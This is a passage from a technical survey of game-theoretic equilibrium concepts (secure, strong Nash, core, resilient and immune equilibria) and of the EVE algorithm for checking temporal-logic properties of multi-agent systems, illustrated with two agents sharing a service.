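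Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński (2005), in *Games with Secure Equilibria*, proposed a concept that excludes such deviations. They assume that each player wants above all to maximise its own payoff and, among outcomes that are equally good for itself, prefers those that are worse for the other player. A *secure equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium for players with these preferences. Equivalently, σ is secure if it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium and, for all agents i ≠ j and every alternative σ′ⱼ,

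if payⱼ(σ₋ⱼ, σ′ⱼ) ≥ payⱼ(σ), then payᵢ(σ₋ⱼ, σ′ⱼ) ≥ payᵢ(σ).

If an agent deviates from the profile without loss to itself, it does not harm anyone else. Chatterjee and colleagues compare such a profile to an enforceable contract.

A and B can make alternation secure by retaliating. Each keeps to its turns until the first collision, then requests in every round. If there is never a collision, B gets the service in every even round. After a collision, B blocks A forever, so A fails to reach its goal. A therefore cannot reach its goal unless B does too. The same is true of B, so neither agent can harm the other without also harming itself. The profile is also subgame-perfect, because after a collision both agents request forever and neither can do better by changing its strategy alone.

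Secure equilibrium also rules out outcomes in which only one agent reaches its goal. Suppose A reaches its goal in some equilibrium and B does not. B could stop A from reaching its goal by requesting in every round, and B would be no worse off, so the equilibrium is not secure. In a secure equilibrium, both agents can succeed through alternation with retaliation, or both can fail by always requesting. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a similar game in which each player wants to visit its own target state infinitely often. It has Nash equilibria in which both players win, only player 2 wins, or neither wins, and secure equilibria in which both win or neither does.

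They also prove that a two-player game of this kind always has a single best combination of payoffs among its secure equilibria, which both players prefer to the others. Their proof covers games in which the players take turns, but A and B move simultaneously, so the theorem does not apply directly. Its conclusion still holds in the running example, where both agents prefer the secure outcome in which both succeed to the one in which both fail.

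With three or more players, there may be no single best outcome. Fisman and colleagues doubted that the concept could be extended beyond two players. Chatterjee and colleagues had already defined it for any number, but they also gave a three-player example with two secure outcomes. Player 1 reaches its goal whatever it does, and its choice determines whether player 2 or player 3 also succeeds. Players 2 and 3 therefore disagree about which outcome is better.

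An advantage for certification is that retaliation is a property of one agent's program. To show that B's strategy retaliates, a certifier checks that every run it can produce satisfies

G F servedA → G F servedB,

whatever A does. This is a worst-case claim, but it is weaker than a guarantee that B will get the service, which no strategy of B's can provide. B's developer could have it checked without access to A's code. If a certifier establishes the matching claim for A, then either both agents reach their goals or neither does. It remains only to show that at least one succeeds.

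Engineers call this *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Each component must meet its specification as long as the others meet theirs. *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Concurrent Reactive Programs with Partial Information* (2014) applies it to two processes that share a critical section, a stretch of code that only one process may execute at a time. A process that requests entry must eventually get in. If a synthesis tool assumes that the processes cooperate, it may produce a process that works only when its partner cooperates. If the tool assumes that they are hostile, the task may be impossible, since a partner could enter the section and never leave. The assume-guarantee approach avoids both problems. *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Digital Contract Signing* (2010) uses it for parties whose first priority is to meet their own objectives and whose second is to keep the others from meeting theirs.

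The retaliation between A and B has to be permanent because the goal G F servedA does not depend on how frequently A is served. Suppose B retaliated for only k rounds after a collision and then resumed taking turns, starting with A's turn. By requesting in every round, A would get the service once in every k + 2 rounds and still reach its goal, while B would get nothing. Temporary retaliation works if A wants the largest possible average share, because requesting in every round would give A one round in k + 2 instead of one in two. Permanent retaliation is dangerous if a network fault can cause a collision, since one such collision would end the service for both agents.

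Whether the profile is secure also depends on the assumption about preferences. The goal of the ticket reseller's agent described earlier is to get the service while B goes without, and B's retaliation prevents this. But since that agent fails whether or not it starves B, starving B leaves it no worse off, and the profile is no longer secure.

The concept can also be too pessimistic. In another example from Chatterjee and colleagues, player 1 either ends the game, so that nobody wins, or passes the move to player 2. Player 2 then chooses whether both players win or only player 2 does. The outcome in which both win is not secure, because player 2 could make player 1 lose and still win. The outcome in which only player 2 wins is not secure either, because player 1, who loses either way, could end the game to make player 2 lose too. The only secure outcome is that nobody wins, which is a poor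 prediction for agents that have no wish to harm each other.

Neither security nor subgame perfection implies the other. Plain alternation is subgame-perfect but not secure. Brice gives an example of the reverse. Two people decide in turn whether to sign a document, and they earn money only if both sign. If both plan never to sign, neither can harm the other, so the profile is secure. But it is not subgame-perfect, because if the first person signed, the second would gain by signing too.

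*On (Subgame Perfect) Secure Equilibrium in Quantitative Reachability Games* (2012) studies a stronger concept, which requires a secure equilibrium after every history. A profile can be secure and subgame-perfect without meeting this requirement. For instance, suppose A and B play alternation with retaliation, but switch to plain alternation if they swap places in round 1. Neither agent can cause the swap alone, so the profile is secure at the start. After a swap, though, A could starve B without lowering its own payoff.

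### Strategies that work whatever the others do

Nash, subgame-perfect and secure equilibria all depend on what the agents expect of one another. A *dominant strategy* does not. It is at least as good for an agent as any alternative, whatever strategies the others use. Formally, σᵢ is dominant for agent i if, for every profile τ,

payᵢ(τ₋ᵢ, σᵢ) ≥ payᵢ(τ).

A profile in which every agent plays a dominant strategy is a *dominant-strategy equilibrium*, and it is always a Nash equilibrium. The dispute game has one, because disputing is never worse for the buyer than accepting the loss, and refunding is never worse for the seller than closing the account. The certifier can therefore expect a refund without knowing what either agent believes about the other, provided that neither agent picks a different strategy that is equally good given what it expects the other to do.

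Neither A nor B has a dominant strategy. Suppose B uses one of two strategies, both of which begin by waiting in round 1. With "reward patience", B then waits for ever if A also waited in round 1, and otherwise requests for ever. With "reward initiative", B then waits for ever if A requested in round 1, and otherwise requests for ever. To reach its goal, A has to wait in round 1 against "reward patience" and request in round 1 against "reward initiative". No strategy can do both, and choosing at random would sometimes fail against at least one of them. The same argument applies to B.

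Dominance is therefore the strongest of these concepts, but agents that respond to each other's past behaviour often have no dominant strategy. An agent does have one if it can secure its goal alone. For example, if A had the priority access described earlier, using it in every round would be a dominant strategy, because A would get the service whatever B did. But B would starve, so a dominant strategy for one agent does not ensure the required property.

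### A scheduler that both agents trust

Even if A and B are both willing to take turns, they have to agree on who goes first. If each expects to start, both request in odd rounds and wait in even ones, and neither ever gets the service. A scheduler that both trust can solve this by announcing whose turn it is.

The relevant concept is *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of actions a at random from a known probability distribution p and tells each agent its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent expects to gain by disobeying. With uᵢ as agent i's payoff, the condition for every agent i, every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative a′ᵢ is

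Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all combinations a₋ᵢ of the other agents' actions. As *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) explains, the agent knows only the distribution and its own recommendation. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium.

Suppose that in a single round of the running example, an agent gets 1 for the service and 0 otherwise. In every Nash equilibrium, at least one agent gets nothing, even if the agents can choose at random. If there is any chance that B will wait, A's best choice is to request with certainty, which leaves B with no chance. A scheduler can give both agents a chance by flipping a fair coin and announcing the winner. Each agent then gets the service with probability 1/2, and the loser gains nothing by requesting anyway, because that would only cause a collision.

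If the scheduler flips the coin in every round, both agents get the service infinitely often with probability 1, so the run has the required property. But the scheduler only makes recommendations, so A could still request in every round and starve B. As under plain alternation, A would lose nothing by doing this unless B retaliates.

Sometimes the mediator has to keep its recommendations private. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs* gives an example in which a mediator chooses with equal probability among three of the four combinations of two players' actions. The following payoffs fit it:

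| | Agent 2 yields | Agent 2 pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Agent 1 pushes** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The mediator never recommends that both push. An agent told to yield therefore thinks that the other is equally likely to yield or push. It expects (3 + 1)/2 = 2 from yielding and (4 + 0)/2 = 2 from pushing, so it has no reason to disobey. An agent told to push knows that the other will yield, and gets 4 instead of 3 by obeying. On average, each agent gets 8/3, for a total of about 5.3, while no Nash equilibrium has a total above 5. If the mediator announced both recommendations, the agents would not always obey, because an agent told to yield would push if it knew that the other would yield.

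In *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022) added correlated equilibria to PRISM-games, a tool for analysing games that involve chance and goals in temporal logic. The agents in their model coordinate through public signals. Across their case studies, correlated equilibria were easier to compute than Nash equilibria, gave the players more equal outcomes and could improve the joint outcome. An operator of a shared marketplace could provide such signals, but agents that meet in an open environment may have no third party they all trust to do so.

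### Comparing the five concepts

For A and B, the most useful profile to certify is alternation with retaliation. It is a Nash, subgame-perfect and secure equilibrium, and its run has the required property. The certifier still needs reason to believe that both agents play it, such as a published protocol that specifies who goes first and how to respond to a collision. The table lists what each concept would require the agents to know or believe.

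| Concept | Deviation it excludes | What each agent must know or believe |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | A change of strategy at the start that benefits the deviator | What strategies the others follow |
| Subgame-perfect equilibrium | A change after any history that benefits the deviator | What the others would do after every history, including after a deviation |
| Secure equilibrium | A change that benefits the deviator, or that harms another agent at no cost to the deviator | What strategies the others follow, including how they retaliate, and that they put their own goals before harming anyone |
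| Dominant-strategy equilibrium | A change that would benefit the deviator against any possible behaviour of the others | Its own goal and the rules of the game, but nothing about the others' strategies |
| Correlated equilibrium | Disobeying a recommendation in a way that benefits the deviator on average | Its own recommendation, the probabilities the mediator uses, and that the others obey |

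## Choosing a concept for coalitions and faulty agents

Every concept so far assumes that agents change their strategies one at a time. If one developer runs several agents, or the agents can exchange messages, they may change together. *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games* (Brenguier, 2013) gives the example of a person who uses a network with both a laptop and a phone. A model may treat the two devices as separate agents, but their owner can coordinate them, and a Nash equilibrium may not be stable against coordinated changes. The same applies to a firm that runs fifty purchasing agents in one marketplace.

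Nash equilibrium also doesn't account for faults. It concerns deviations that benefit the deviator, but a broken agent deviates whether or not it benefits. Brenguier points out that the other agents may punish a deviator without regard for anyone else's payoff, so one faulty device could stop the whole protocol. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* lists collusion and faulty behaviour among the concept's weaknesses. Most research on rational verification still uses Nash equilibrium and its refinements, according to *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026).

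### Coalitions that deviate for gain

A *coalition* is a set of agents that deviate together. Robert Aumann extended Nash equilibrium to coalitions with the concept of *strong Nash equilibrium*, which has a weaker and a stricter version. Let σ be a strategy profile, and let τ be any profile that differs from σ only in the strategies of a coalition C. In the weaker version, which Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative concurrent games*, use, a coalition deviates only if every member gains. The profile σ is then a strong Nash equilibrium if there are no C and τ such that

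payᵢ(τ) > payᵢ(σ) for every i in C.

In the stricter version, a coalition also deviates if some members gain and none loses. The inequality becomes ≥ for every member and > for at least one.

Both versions exclude the deadlock in which A and B always request. Neither agent can gain alone, but both reach their goals if they switch to alternation together. The versions differ on the profile in which A always requests and B always waits. The weaker version allows this profile because no coalition can make all its members better off: A already reaches its goal, and B cannot reach its own without A's help. The stricter version excludes it because a joint switch to alternation helps B without hurting A.

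Under the stricter version, the required property holds on every equilibrium run, although it does not hold on every Nash equilibrium run. This result assumes that A agrees to a change that gains it nothing. Secure equilibrium assumes the opposite, that an agent prefers to harm others when its own outcome is unaffected. The result also depends on the form of the goals. Suppose A and B each want the largest possible average share of the service. If A gets every round, any positive share for B must reduce A's share, so even the stricter version accepts the profile in which B starves.

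A game may have no strong Nash equilibrium. In the delegation game described earlier, two agents get 99 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It is not a strong Nash equilibrium, because both agents would gain by switching to cooperation together, so the game has none. But the switch would not last, because each agent could then get 100 by defecting again.

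Under *coalition-proof Nash equilibrium*, a joint deviation counts against an outcome only if no smaller group within the coalition would then want to deviate further. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) recommends the concept for players who can discuss their strategies but cannot make binding commitments. Mutual defection is coalition-proof, but the deadlock between A and B is not, because the alternation they would switch to is itself an equilibrium.

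### The core and the response of outsiders

Strong Nash equilibrium assumes that agents outside the coalition keep their strategies when it deviates. Gutierrez and colleagues consider this implausible when agents can form binding agreements, because the outsiders would respond. They therefore adapt the *core*, a concept from cooperative game theory. A coalition has a *beneficial deviation* if none of its members reaches their goal under the current profile, but they have a joint strategy that ensures they all do, whatever the outsiders do. The core contains every profile from which no coalition has a beneficial deviation.

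The core excludes the deadlock, since A and B together can guarantee success for both. It includes the profile in which A always requests and B always waits, because B has no strategy that achieves its goal whatever A does. It also includes some profiles that are not Nash equilibria. Suppose A requests only in odd rounds and B always waits. B could reach its goal by requesting in even rounds, but A might respond by requesting in every round, so B's deviation might fail.

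If outsiders would have to give up their own goals to stop a coalition, the coalition has little reason to fear them. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore also define a *strong core*. Under this concept, a coalition of agents that miss their goals can deviate only if the deviation succeeds when the outsiders keep their strategies. It must also succeed against every response by the outsiders that lets all the agents that originally met their goals still meet them.

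This changes the result for the profile in which A requests in odd rounds and B waits. B can switch to its part in alternation with retaliation, and it then succeeds if A keeps to odd rounds. If A blocks B, A also loses the service for good. A therefore cannot stop B and still reach its own goal, so the profile is not in the strong core.

For agents with LTL goals, the core always contains at least one profile. A search for one can start from any profile. If a coalition has a beneficial deviation, its members adopt it and keep those strategies from then on. They reach their goals whatever anyone else does, so they never take part in a later deviation. Each deviation therefore adds at least one agent to the group certain to succeed, so with n agents the search stops after at most n deviations.

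The strong core is never empty with two or three players, but a computer search by Gutierrez and colleagues found a four-player game where it is empty. The ordinary core can also be empty if three or more agents maximise long-run averages. A certifier who chooses one of these concepts should check that some profile satisfies it, because otherwise a claim about "every stable run" may be true only because no stable runs exist.

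The counterparts of E-Nash and A-Nash for the core are *E-Core* and *A-Core*. E-Core is the problem of deciding whether a property holds on some run of a profile in the core, and A-Core is the problem of deciding whether it holds on every such run. With two or more agents and LTL goals, both problems are 2EXPTIME-complete, so their worst-case running time is doubly exponential. The known method for the strong core adds another exponential. These concepts assume that agreements can be made binding, but the theory does not model how. For agents of different firms, a contract enforced by a court or a platform might serve this purpose.

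### Coalitions that do harm

A coalition can also harm outsiders without gaining anything. Brice, Raskin and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect*, extend secure equilibrium to coalitions in order to exclude this. With σ and τ as before, a coalition C has a *harmful deviation* if

payᵢ(τ) ≥ payᵢ(σ) for every i in C, and payⱼ(τ) < payⱼ(σ) for some j outside C.

A *strong secure equilibrium* is a profile from which no coalition has a harmful deviation. The table applies all these concepts to the running example, with the goals G F servedA and G F servedB.

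| Profile | Strong Nash (every member gains) | Strong Nash (some gain, none loses) | Core | Strong secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation with retaliation | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Plain alternation | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A always requests, B always waits | yes | no | yes | no |
| Both always request | no | no | no | yes |

Plain alternation is not strong secure because A can starve B and still reach its goal. The arrangement where A always requests and B always waits also fails, because B can block A without becoming worse off. Deadlock is strong secure, but only because neither agent reaches its goal, so nobody can make either of them worse off. A certifier therefore has to check separately that the agents reach their goals.

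Brice and colleagues combine the two requirements in their definition of a *safe protocol*. They specify what would wrong each agent, such as sending an item and receiving nothing in return. A protocol is safe if no coalition can wrong an outsider without wronging one of its own members. A protocol often leaves details open. For instance, it may tell an agent to wait between one and seven time units before it sends. Brice and colleagues prove that a protocol is safe exactly when every way of filling in these details gives a strong secure equilibrium that wrongs nobody.

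The main application is fair exchange, in which either both parties get what they were promised or neither gets anything. If Alice buys digital art from Bob online, whoever sends first risks getting nothing back. The traditional definition requires fairness on every possible run of the protocol, and an earlier result shows that this is impossible without a trusted third party.

Rational self-interest can be a sufficient assumption for repeated exchange among three agents. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie each have an endless supply of items for the other two. They take turns acting as intermediary, and if an agent breaks the rules, the others stop dealing with it. Charlie could help Alice get one more item from Bob than she sends him, but Bob would then stop dealing with both of them. Alice would still come out ahead, while Charlie would lose a trading partner without gaining an extra item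 himself. If Charlie is rational, he therefore refuses to help.

This argument fails if one developer runs both Alice and Charlie and cares only about their combined payoff, since Alice's gain may outweigh Charlie's loss. When the certifier cannot rely on an agent's motives, Brice models the agent as a player that wins on every run and so has nothing to lose by joining an attack. If Charlie is such a player, Alice and Charlie have a harmful deviation, and the protocol is not safe. A fully trusted agent is modelled as a player that loses whenever anyone else does, so it can never belong to a coalition with a harmful deviation.

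The network that carries the messages can also be modelled as a player. It has no interests of its own, so it may help any coalition, for example by delaying a message. Brice and colleagues assume only that it eventually delivers every message, and they disregard attacks in which it doesn't. Without this assumption, the network could deliver Bob's item to Alice but never deliver hers to Bob. Even a trusted third party could not help Bob then, because Alice would already have sent her item.

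### The deviator game

Checking every coalition and every joint deviation separately would be hopeless, because the number of coalitions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Brice instead adapts a construction by Brenguier, the *deviator game*, which replaces all the agents with two opponents. Prover claims that an equilibrium with certain payoffs and a certain property exists, and Challenger tries to refute her. For agents that act simultaneously, the game goes as follows:

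1. Play starts in the initial state of the original game, with an empty set D of deviators.
2. Prover proposes an action for every agent.
3. Challenger accepts the proposal or changes the actions of one or more agents. Every agent whose action he changes joins D and stays there.
4. The actions that Challenger settled on determine the next state, and the players return to step 2. This continues for ever.

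When D stays empty, Challenger wins if the run lacks the property or gives any agent a payoff other than the one Prover claimed. When D is not empty, Challenger wins if every agent in D gets at least its claimed payoff and some agent outside D gets less than its claimed payoff. In Brice's version, the agents take turns, so Challenger changes only one agent's move at a time. Brice proves that Prover has a winning strategy exactly when a strong secure equilibrium exists with the claimed payoffs and property.

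Suppose Prover claims that A and B have a strong secure equilibrium in which both reach their goals. If she proposes plain alternation, Challenger makes A request in B's turns as well. D is then {A}, and Challenger wins because A still gets the service in odd rounds while B never gets it. If she instead proposes alternation with retaliation, the same interference causes a collision, after which she proposes that both agents request in every round. A never gets the service again, so a member of D falls short of its claimed payoff. Challenger could rescue A by making B wait, but B would then join D, leaving no agent outside D to harm.

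With n agents there are 2ⁿ possible sets D, so the deviator game can be exponentially larger than the original. But since D never shrinks, an algorithm can handle one set at a time without storing the whole game. Brice uses this to show that the problem is PSPACE-complete for *parity games*. The algorithm uses memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the game, although it may take exponential time, and the problem is as hard as any solvable with that much memory.

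In a parity game, every state has a number for each agent, and an agent wins if the smallest of its numbers that recurs infinitely often is even. The goal G F servedA fits this form if A's number is 0 in the state servedA and 1 in every other state. More complicated goals need an automaton that reads the run and tracks progress. With a separate automaton for each agent, the problem becomes complete for exponential time. If the number of agents and the range of numbers are fixed, it can be solved in polynomial time. Small deployments are therefore much easier to check than large ones.

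### Tolerating coalitions and faults together

A deployment may contain colluding agents and faulty ones at the same time. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006), set a limit on the number of each. A profile σ is *k-resilient* if, for every coalition C of at most k agents and every τ that differs from σ only in C's strategies,

payᵢ(τ) ≤ payᵢ(σ) for every i in C.

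Resilience is stricter than either version of strong Nash equilibrium for coalitions of the same size, because it rules out any deviation that benefits one member, even if the others lose. Abraham and colleagues give several reasons for this. An attacker may have hijacked some of the agents, and one member of a coalition may threaten the others or pay them to go along. A developer that runs several agents can also sacrifice one for another. But the requirement may be impossible to meet. If A and B each want the largest possible share of the service, no profile is 2-resilient, because the two can always agree to give every round to one that does not already get them all.

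The corresponding condition for faults is *t-immunity*. For every set T of at most t agents and every τ that differs from σ only in T's strategies,

payⱼ(τ) ≥ payⱼ(σ) for every j outside T.

*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) compares the agents in T to faulty players or adversaries, whose identities and actions nobody knows in advance. Brenguier defines a *(k,t)-robust equilibrium* as a profile that is both k-resilient and t-immune. He also allows a tolerance r, so that up to t faulty agents may lower any other agent's payoff by at most r.

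The running example shows how demanding immunity is. If A is faulty and requests in every round, B never gets the service, whatever B does, and the same holds with the roles swapped. So no profile in which either agent reaches its goal is 1-immune. The deadlock, however, is a (1,1)-robust equilibrium, because neither agent can gain by deviating alone and neither has anything to lose. Protecting B from a faulty A requires changing the service, for example by having it reject requests that arrive out of turn.

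Small details of a program can decide whether it is resilient. Brenguier describes a file server whose table has room for two waiting clients. The programmer makes two choices about how the server fills and empties the table, which gives four possible designs. In three of them, a client can jump the queue by reconnecting at the right moment, so no strategy profile is even 1-resilient.

Abraham and colleagues show that a designer can sometimes achieve high resilience by keeping agents uncertain. In their example, n agents each hold a share of a secret, and m shares are needed to reconstruct it. Everyone wants to learn the secret, but an agent might prefer to withhold its own share and be the only one to learn it. A trusted mediator therefore sends out fresh shares in stages. In each stage, the shares encode the real secret with probability α and are otherwise worthless. The agents can't tell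 which until they have pooled their shares, and the protocol ends if anyone withholds one.

Suppose an agent gets 1 if everyone learns the secret, at most 2 if it learns the secret and others do not, and 0 if nobody does. An agent that withholds its share gets at most 2α on average, while one that cooperates eventually gets 1. If α is at most 1/2, no member of a coalition of fewer than m agents gains by withholding. The drawback is delay, since the agents need 1/α stages on average. Abraham and colleagues then replace the mediator with cryptography.

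Finding a robust equilibrium automatically is harder when agents may choose at random. For long-run average payoffs, Brenguier shows that if strategies may use both memory and randomness, no algorithm can always decide whether a robust equilibrium exists, even with three agents, k = 1 and t = 0. If strategies are deterministic, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and Brenguier solves it using the deviator game.

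The certifier also has to choose k, the maximum coalition size, and t, the maximum number of faulty agents. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* defends a limit on coalition size on the grounds that large coalitions are hard to coordinate. This argument is weak when the agents are AIs, since a developer can send the same instruction to a thousand copies at once. A low t is just as risky if many agents run the same model, because copies share flaws and can fail together. It is safer to count all copies that one developer controls as a possible coalition, and all agents that run the same model as a possible group of faulty agents.

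### Retaliation when accidents happen

Alternation with retaliation meets every condition in the table above, but it relies on collisions being deliberate. Suppose that in each round of normal play, the agent whose turn it is to wait has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending a stray request, perhaps because of a network fault. The first collision then comes after 1,000 rounds on average, or about 17 minutes if a round lasts one second. The chance of getting through 5,000 rounds without a collision is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%. A collision eventually happens with probability 1, and both agents request forever after it, so the probability that they both keep getting the service infinitely often is 0.

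Retaliation that lasts only k rounds allows the agents to recover. Here k is a number of rounds, not the size of a coalition. But, as in the earlier calculation, if A requests all the time, it still gets the service once every k + 2 rounds, so a fixed k does not deter an agent that only wants the service infinitely often.

Retaliation without a fixed length can deter such an agent and still let alternation recover from accidents. Suppose an agent whose turn is spoiled keeps requesting the service until it gets it, and alternation then resumes with the other agent's turn. If A blocks B forever, A never gets the service again either, so A can reach its goal only by letting B have its turns. An accidental request usually wastes only one round, because the agent that sent it waits in the next.

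A fixed k is enough if A values its average share, which constant interference cuts from 1/2 to 1/(k + 2). If A spoils only one in every j of B's turns, it gets j rounds out of every 2j + k, which is still less than half. When collisions are accidental, there are on average 999 useful rounds before each collision and k rounds of retaliation after it, so the service is useful in 999 out of every 1,000 + k rounds.

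| Length of retaliation | A's share if it always interferes | Useful rounds with accidents only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 1/3 | 99.8% |
| 10 rounds | 1/12 | 98.9% |
| 100 rounds | 1/102 | 90.8% |
| for ever | 0 | 0% |

A single round of retaliation is enough to deter A if A cares only about its own share. More rounds may be necessary if A also benefits from B's failure, as the ticket reseller's agent does. Let w be the value to A of starving B completely, measured in the same units as its share. With k rounds of retaliation, A gains from interfering if 1/(k + 2) + w > 1/2, which means w > k/(2(k + 2)). Two rounds deter A if w is at most 1/4, and ten rounds deter it if w is at most 5/12. If w is 1/2 or more, no finite number of rounds deters A.

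## Checking temporal-logic goals by algorithm

The game between A and B is small enough to analyse by hand. With more agents or longer goals, a certifier needs an algorithm that takes the game, the goals and the required property, and answers E-Nash or A-Nash. Gutierrez and colleagues describe one in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, and it is the one that the tool EVE runs. An agent that reaches its goal has no reason to deviate, so a run is stable as long as the others can deter the agents that miss their goals. The algorithm looks for such runs in six steps:

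1. Turn each agent's LTL goal into an automaton that reads the run and tracks progress towards the goal.
2. Combine the automata with the game to form one larger game.
3. Pick a set of agents that are to reach their goals, the *winners*. All other agents are *losers*.
4. For each loser, compute the states from which the other agents together can keep its goal false.
5. Delete all other states, and every move that would let a loser reach one of them by changing its own action.
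6. Search what remains for a run that satisfies every winner's goal. If there is none, go back to step 3 and pick another set.

The game has a Nash equilibrium if and only if the search succeeds for some set of winners.

### From formulas to numbers

The automata in step 1 are *deterministic parity automata*. They number their states as in the parity games described earlier: an automaton accepts a run if the smallest number that recurs infinitely often is even. For every LTL formula there is a parity automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula. Three goals from earlier sections show how the numbers work:

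| Goal | What the automaton remembers | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| G F servedA | whether A has just got the service | 0 if it has, 1 if not |
| F refund | whether a refund has ever happened | 1 before the refund, 0 from then on |
| G F servedA ∧ F G ¬servedB | which agent, if any, has just got the service | 1 for B, 2 for A, 3 for neither |

The last goal is the ticket reseller's. If B gets the service infinitely often, the number 1 recurs and the goal fails. If B eventually stops getting the service but A keeps getting it, the smallest recurring number is 2 and the reseller reaches its goal.

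A state of the combined game consists of a state of the original game and a state of each automaton. The agents have the same actions as before, and therefore the same strategies. Gutierrez and colleagues prove that the same strategy profiles are Nash equilibria in both games.

The combined game is easier to analyse because a parity goal depends only on which states the run visits infinitely often, not on how it began. The formula F refund can be satisfied by a single refund early in the run, but in the combined game the automaton records that refund in its state. As a result, the other agents can start punishing a deviator at any time with the same effect, and they need to know only the current state to do it.

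In the running example, the automata store no information beyond what is in the game state, so the numbers can go directly on the four original states.

### Punishment regions

An agent's *punishment region* is the set of states from which the other agents have a joint strategy that keeps the agent's goal false whatever the agent does. To compute the region, the algorithm merges all the other agents into a single opponent. In each round, the opponent chooses its actions and the agent replies after seeing them. The agent gets this advantage because a punishment must work against every strategy the agent could use, including one that happens to anticipate every move the others make.

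The result is a two-player parity game, a well-studied problem. Nobody knows whether parity games can always be solved in polynomial time, but the best known algorithms come close.

In the running example, B can keep A from ever getting the service again by requesting in every round. B can do this from every state, so A's punishment region contains all four states. B's punishment region also contains all four.

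Step 5 also deletes moves, which are combinations of actions, one for each agent. The algorithm keeps a move only if no loser could have left its punishment region by changing only its own action in that round while the others acted as planned. In the running example, nothing is outside the punishment regions, so the algorithm deletes nothing.

The deletions become visible if we change the service slightly, so that an agent that has just got it may lock it and keep it for all later rounds. Once A gets the service, B can no longer stop A from reaching its goal, so servedA is outside A's punishment region. If A is a loser, the algorithm deletes servedA and every move in which B waits while the service is unlocked, because A could have requested the service in that round and got it.

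### The four winner sets

With two agents, there are four possible sets of winners. For each set, the table shows a run that the search finds in the original game and one that it finds in the version with locking.

| Winners | Run in the original game | Moves that remain with locking | Run with locking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A and B take turns | all | A and B take turns and neither locks |
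| A only | A gets every round | those in which B could not have got the service | A gets every round |
| B only | B gets every round | those in which A could not have got the service | B gets every round |
| neither | both wait for ever | those in which both request | both request for ever |

The last row shows the effect of the deletions. In the original game, both agents can wait forever in equilibrium, because each can respond to a deviation by blocking the other. With locking, an agent that succeeds once keeps the service permanently, so waiting is no longer stable. The only equilibrium run without a winner then consists entirely of collisions.

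The search does not check that the losers miss their goals. If a loser does reach its goal, it has even less reason to deviate.

### Why the search finds exactly the equilibrium runs

If the search finds a run, each agent can follow a strategy that stores the state of the game, the agent's place in the run, and which loser deviated first, if any. The agent plays its part in the run until a loser deviates, then joins the others in punishing that loser.

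This profile is a Nash equilibrium. The winners' goals are already met, so they cannot gain by deviating. The algorithm has deleted every move that would let a loser deviate to a state outside its punishment region, so a loser that deviates lands inside that region, and from there the others keep its goal false. The strategies need only finite memory, because whenever a suitable run exists, so does one that eventually repeats the same cycle.

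We still need to show that the algorithm misses no equilibrium. Take any Nash equilibrium, and call the agents that reach their goals in it winners and the rest losers. Suppose its run used a move that the algorithm deletes. Then some loser could have changed its action at that point and reached a state outside its punishment region. From that state, no joint strategy of the other agents blocks the loser's goal against every reply, so at least one reply defeats the strategies they actually use. The loser could have used that reply to reach its goal, which contradicts the assumption that the profile was an equilibrium.

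The proof provides punishments only for losers, since a winner cannot gain by deviating. When A and B are both winners, the algorithm may therefore return plain alternation, in which A can starve B without making itself worse off. A certifier who wants alternation with retaliation has to check for it separately.

The punishing agents also ignore their own goals, so the algorithm accepts runs that depend on non-credible threats, such as the one in which the buyer's agent accepts its loss. Checking for subgame-perfect equilibrium requires other methods.

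### One search for E-Nash and A-Nash

The algorithm answers E-Nash by searching in step 6 for a run that satisfies the required property as well as the winners' goals. It builds a separate automaton for the property and is otherwise unchanged. In the running example, the search succeeds when A and B are both winners and take turns.

To answer A-Nash, the algorithm looks for an equilibrium run on which the required property is false. In the running example, it finds one where A is the only winner, because A gets every round and B starves. The answer is then no, and the strategies that produce this run serve as a counterexample, much like the faulty run that an ordinary model checker returns. If no such run exists, the answer is yes, which includes the case where the game has no equilibrium.

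Which agents win in the equilibrium run also matters. Suppose A is the reseller's agent, which wants B's successes to stop. A and B then cannot both win, but the answer to E-Nash is still yes because there is an equilibrium in which only B wins. In it, the agents can take turns, and B's threat to request for ever deters A from deviating. Since A never reaches its goal in this equilibrium, any action missing from the model that would help A is a more serious risk than it would be for an agent that does reach its goal.

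A tool that can only determine whether a game has an equilibrium can still solve E-Nash, which asks whether some equilibrium satisfies a required property. The modeller adds two dummy agents that each choose "true" or "false" at the start. One dummy's goal is that the property holds or the two choices match, and the other's is that the property holds or the choices differ. If the property fails on a run, exactly one dummy misses its goal and could achieve it by switching its choice, so the run does not come from an equilibrium. The enlarged game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the original game has one that satisfies the property.

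### Where the doubly exponential cost comes from

Step 1 takes most of the computation. Translating an LTL formula into an automaton that may guess can make it exponentially larger, and removing the guesses can make it exponentially larger again. For a goal γ of length |γ|, the parity automaton may have around 2^(2^|γ|) states and 2^|γ| different numbers. For lengths 3, 4 and 5, that is around 256, 65,536 and 4.3 billion states. These are upper limits, and many useful formulas stay far below them. For example, the automaton for G F servedA has two states.

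The combined game multiplies the automata together. With |St| states in the original game and n agents, it has up to

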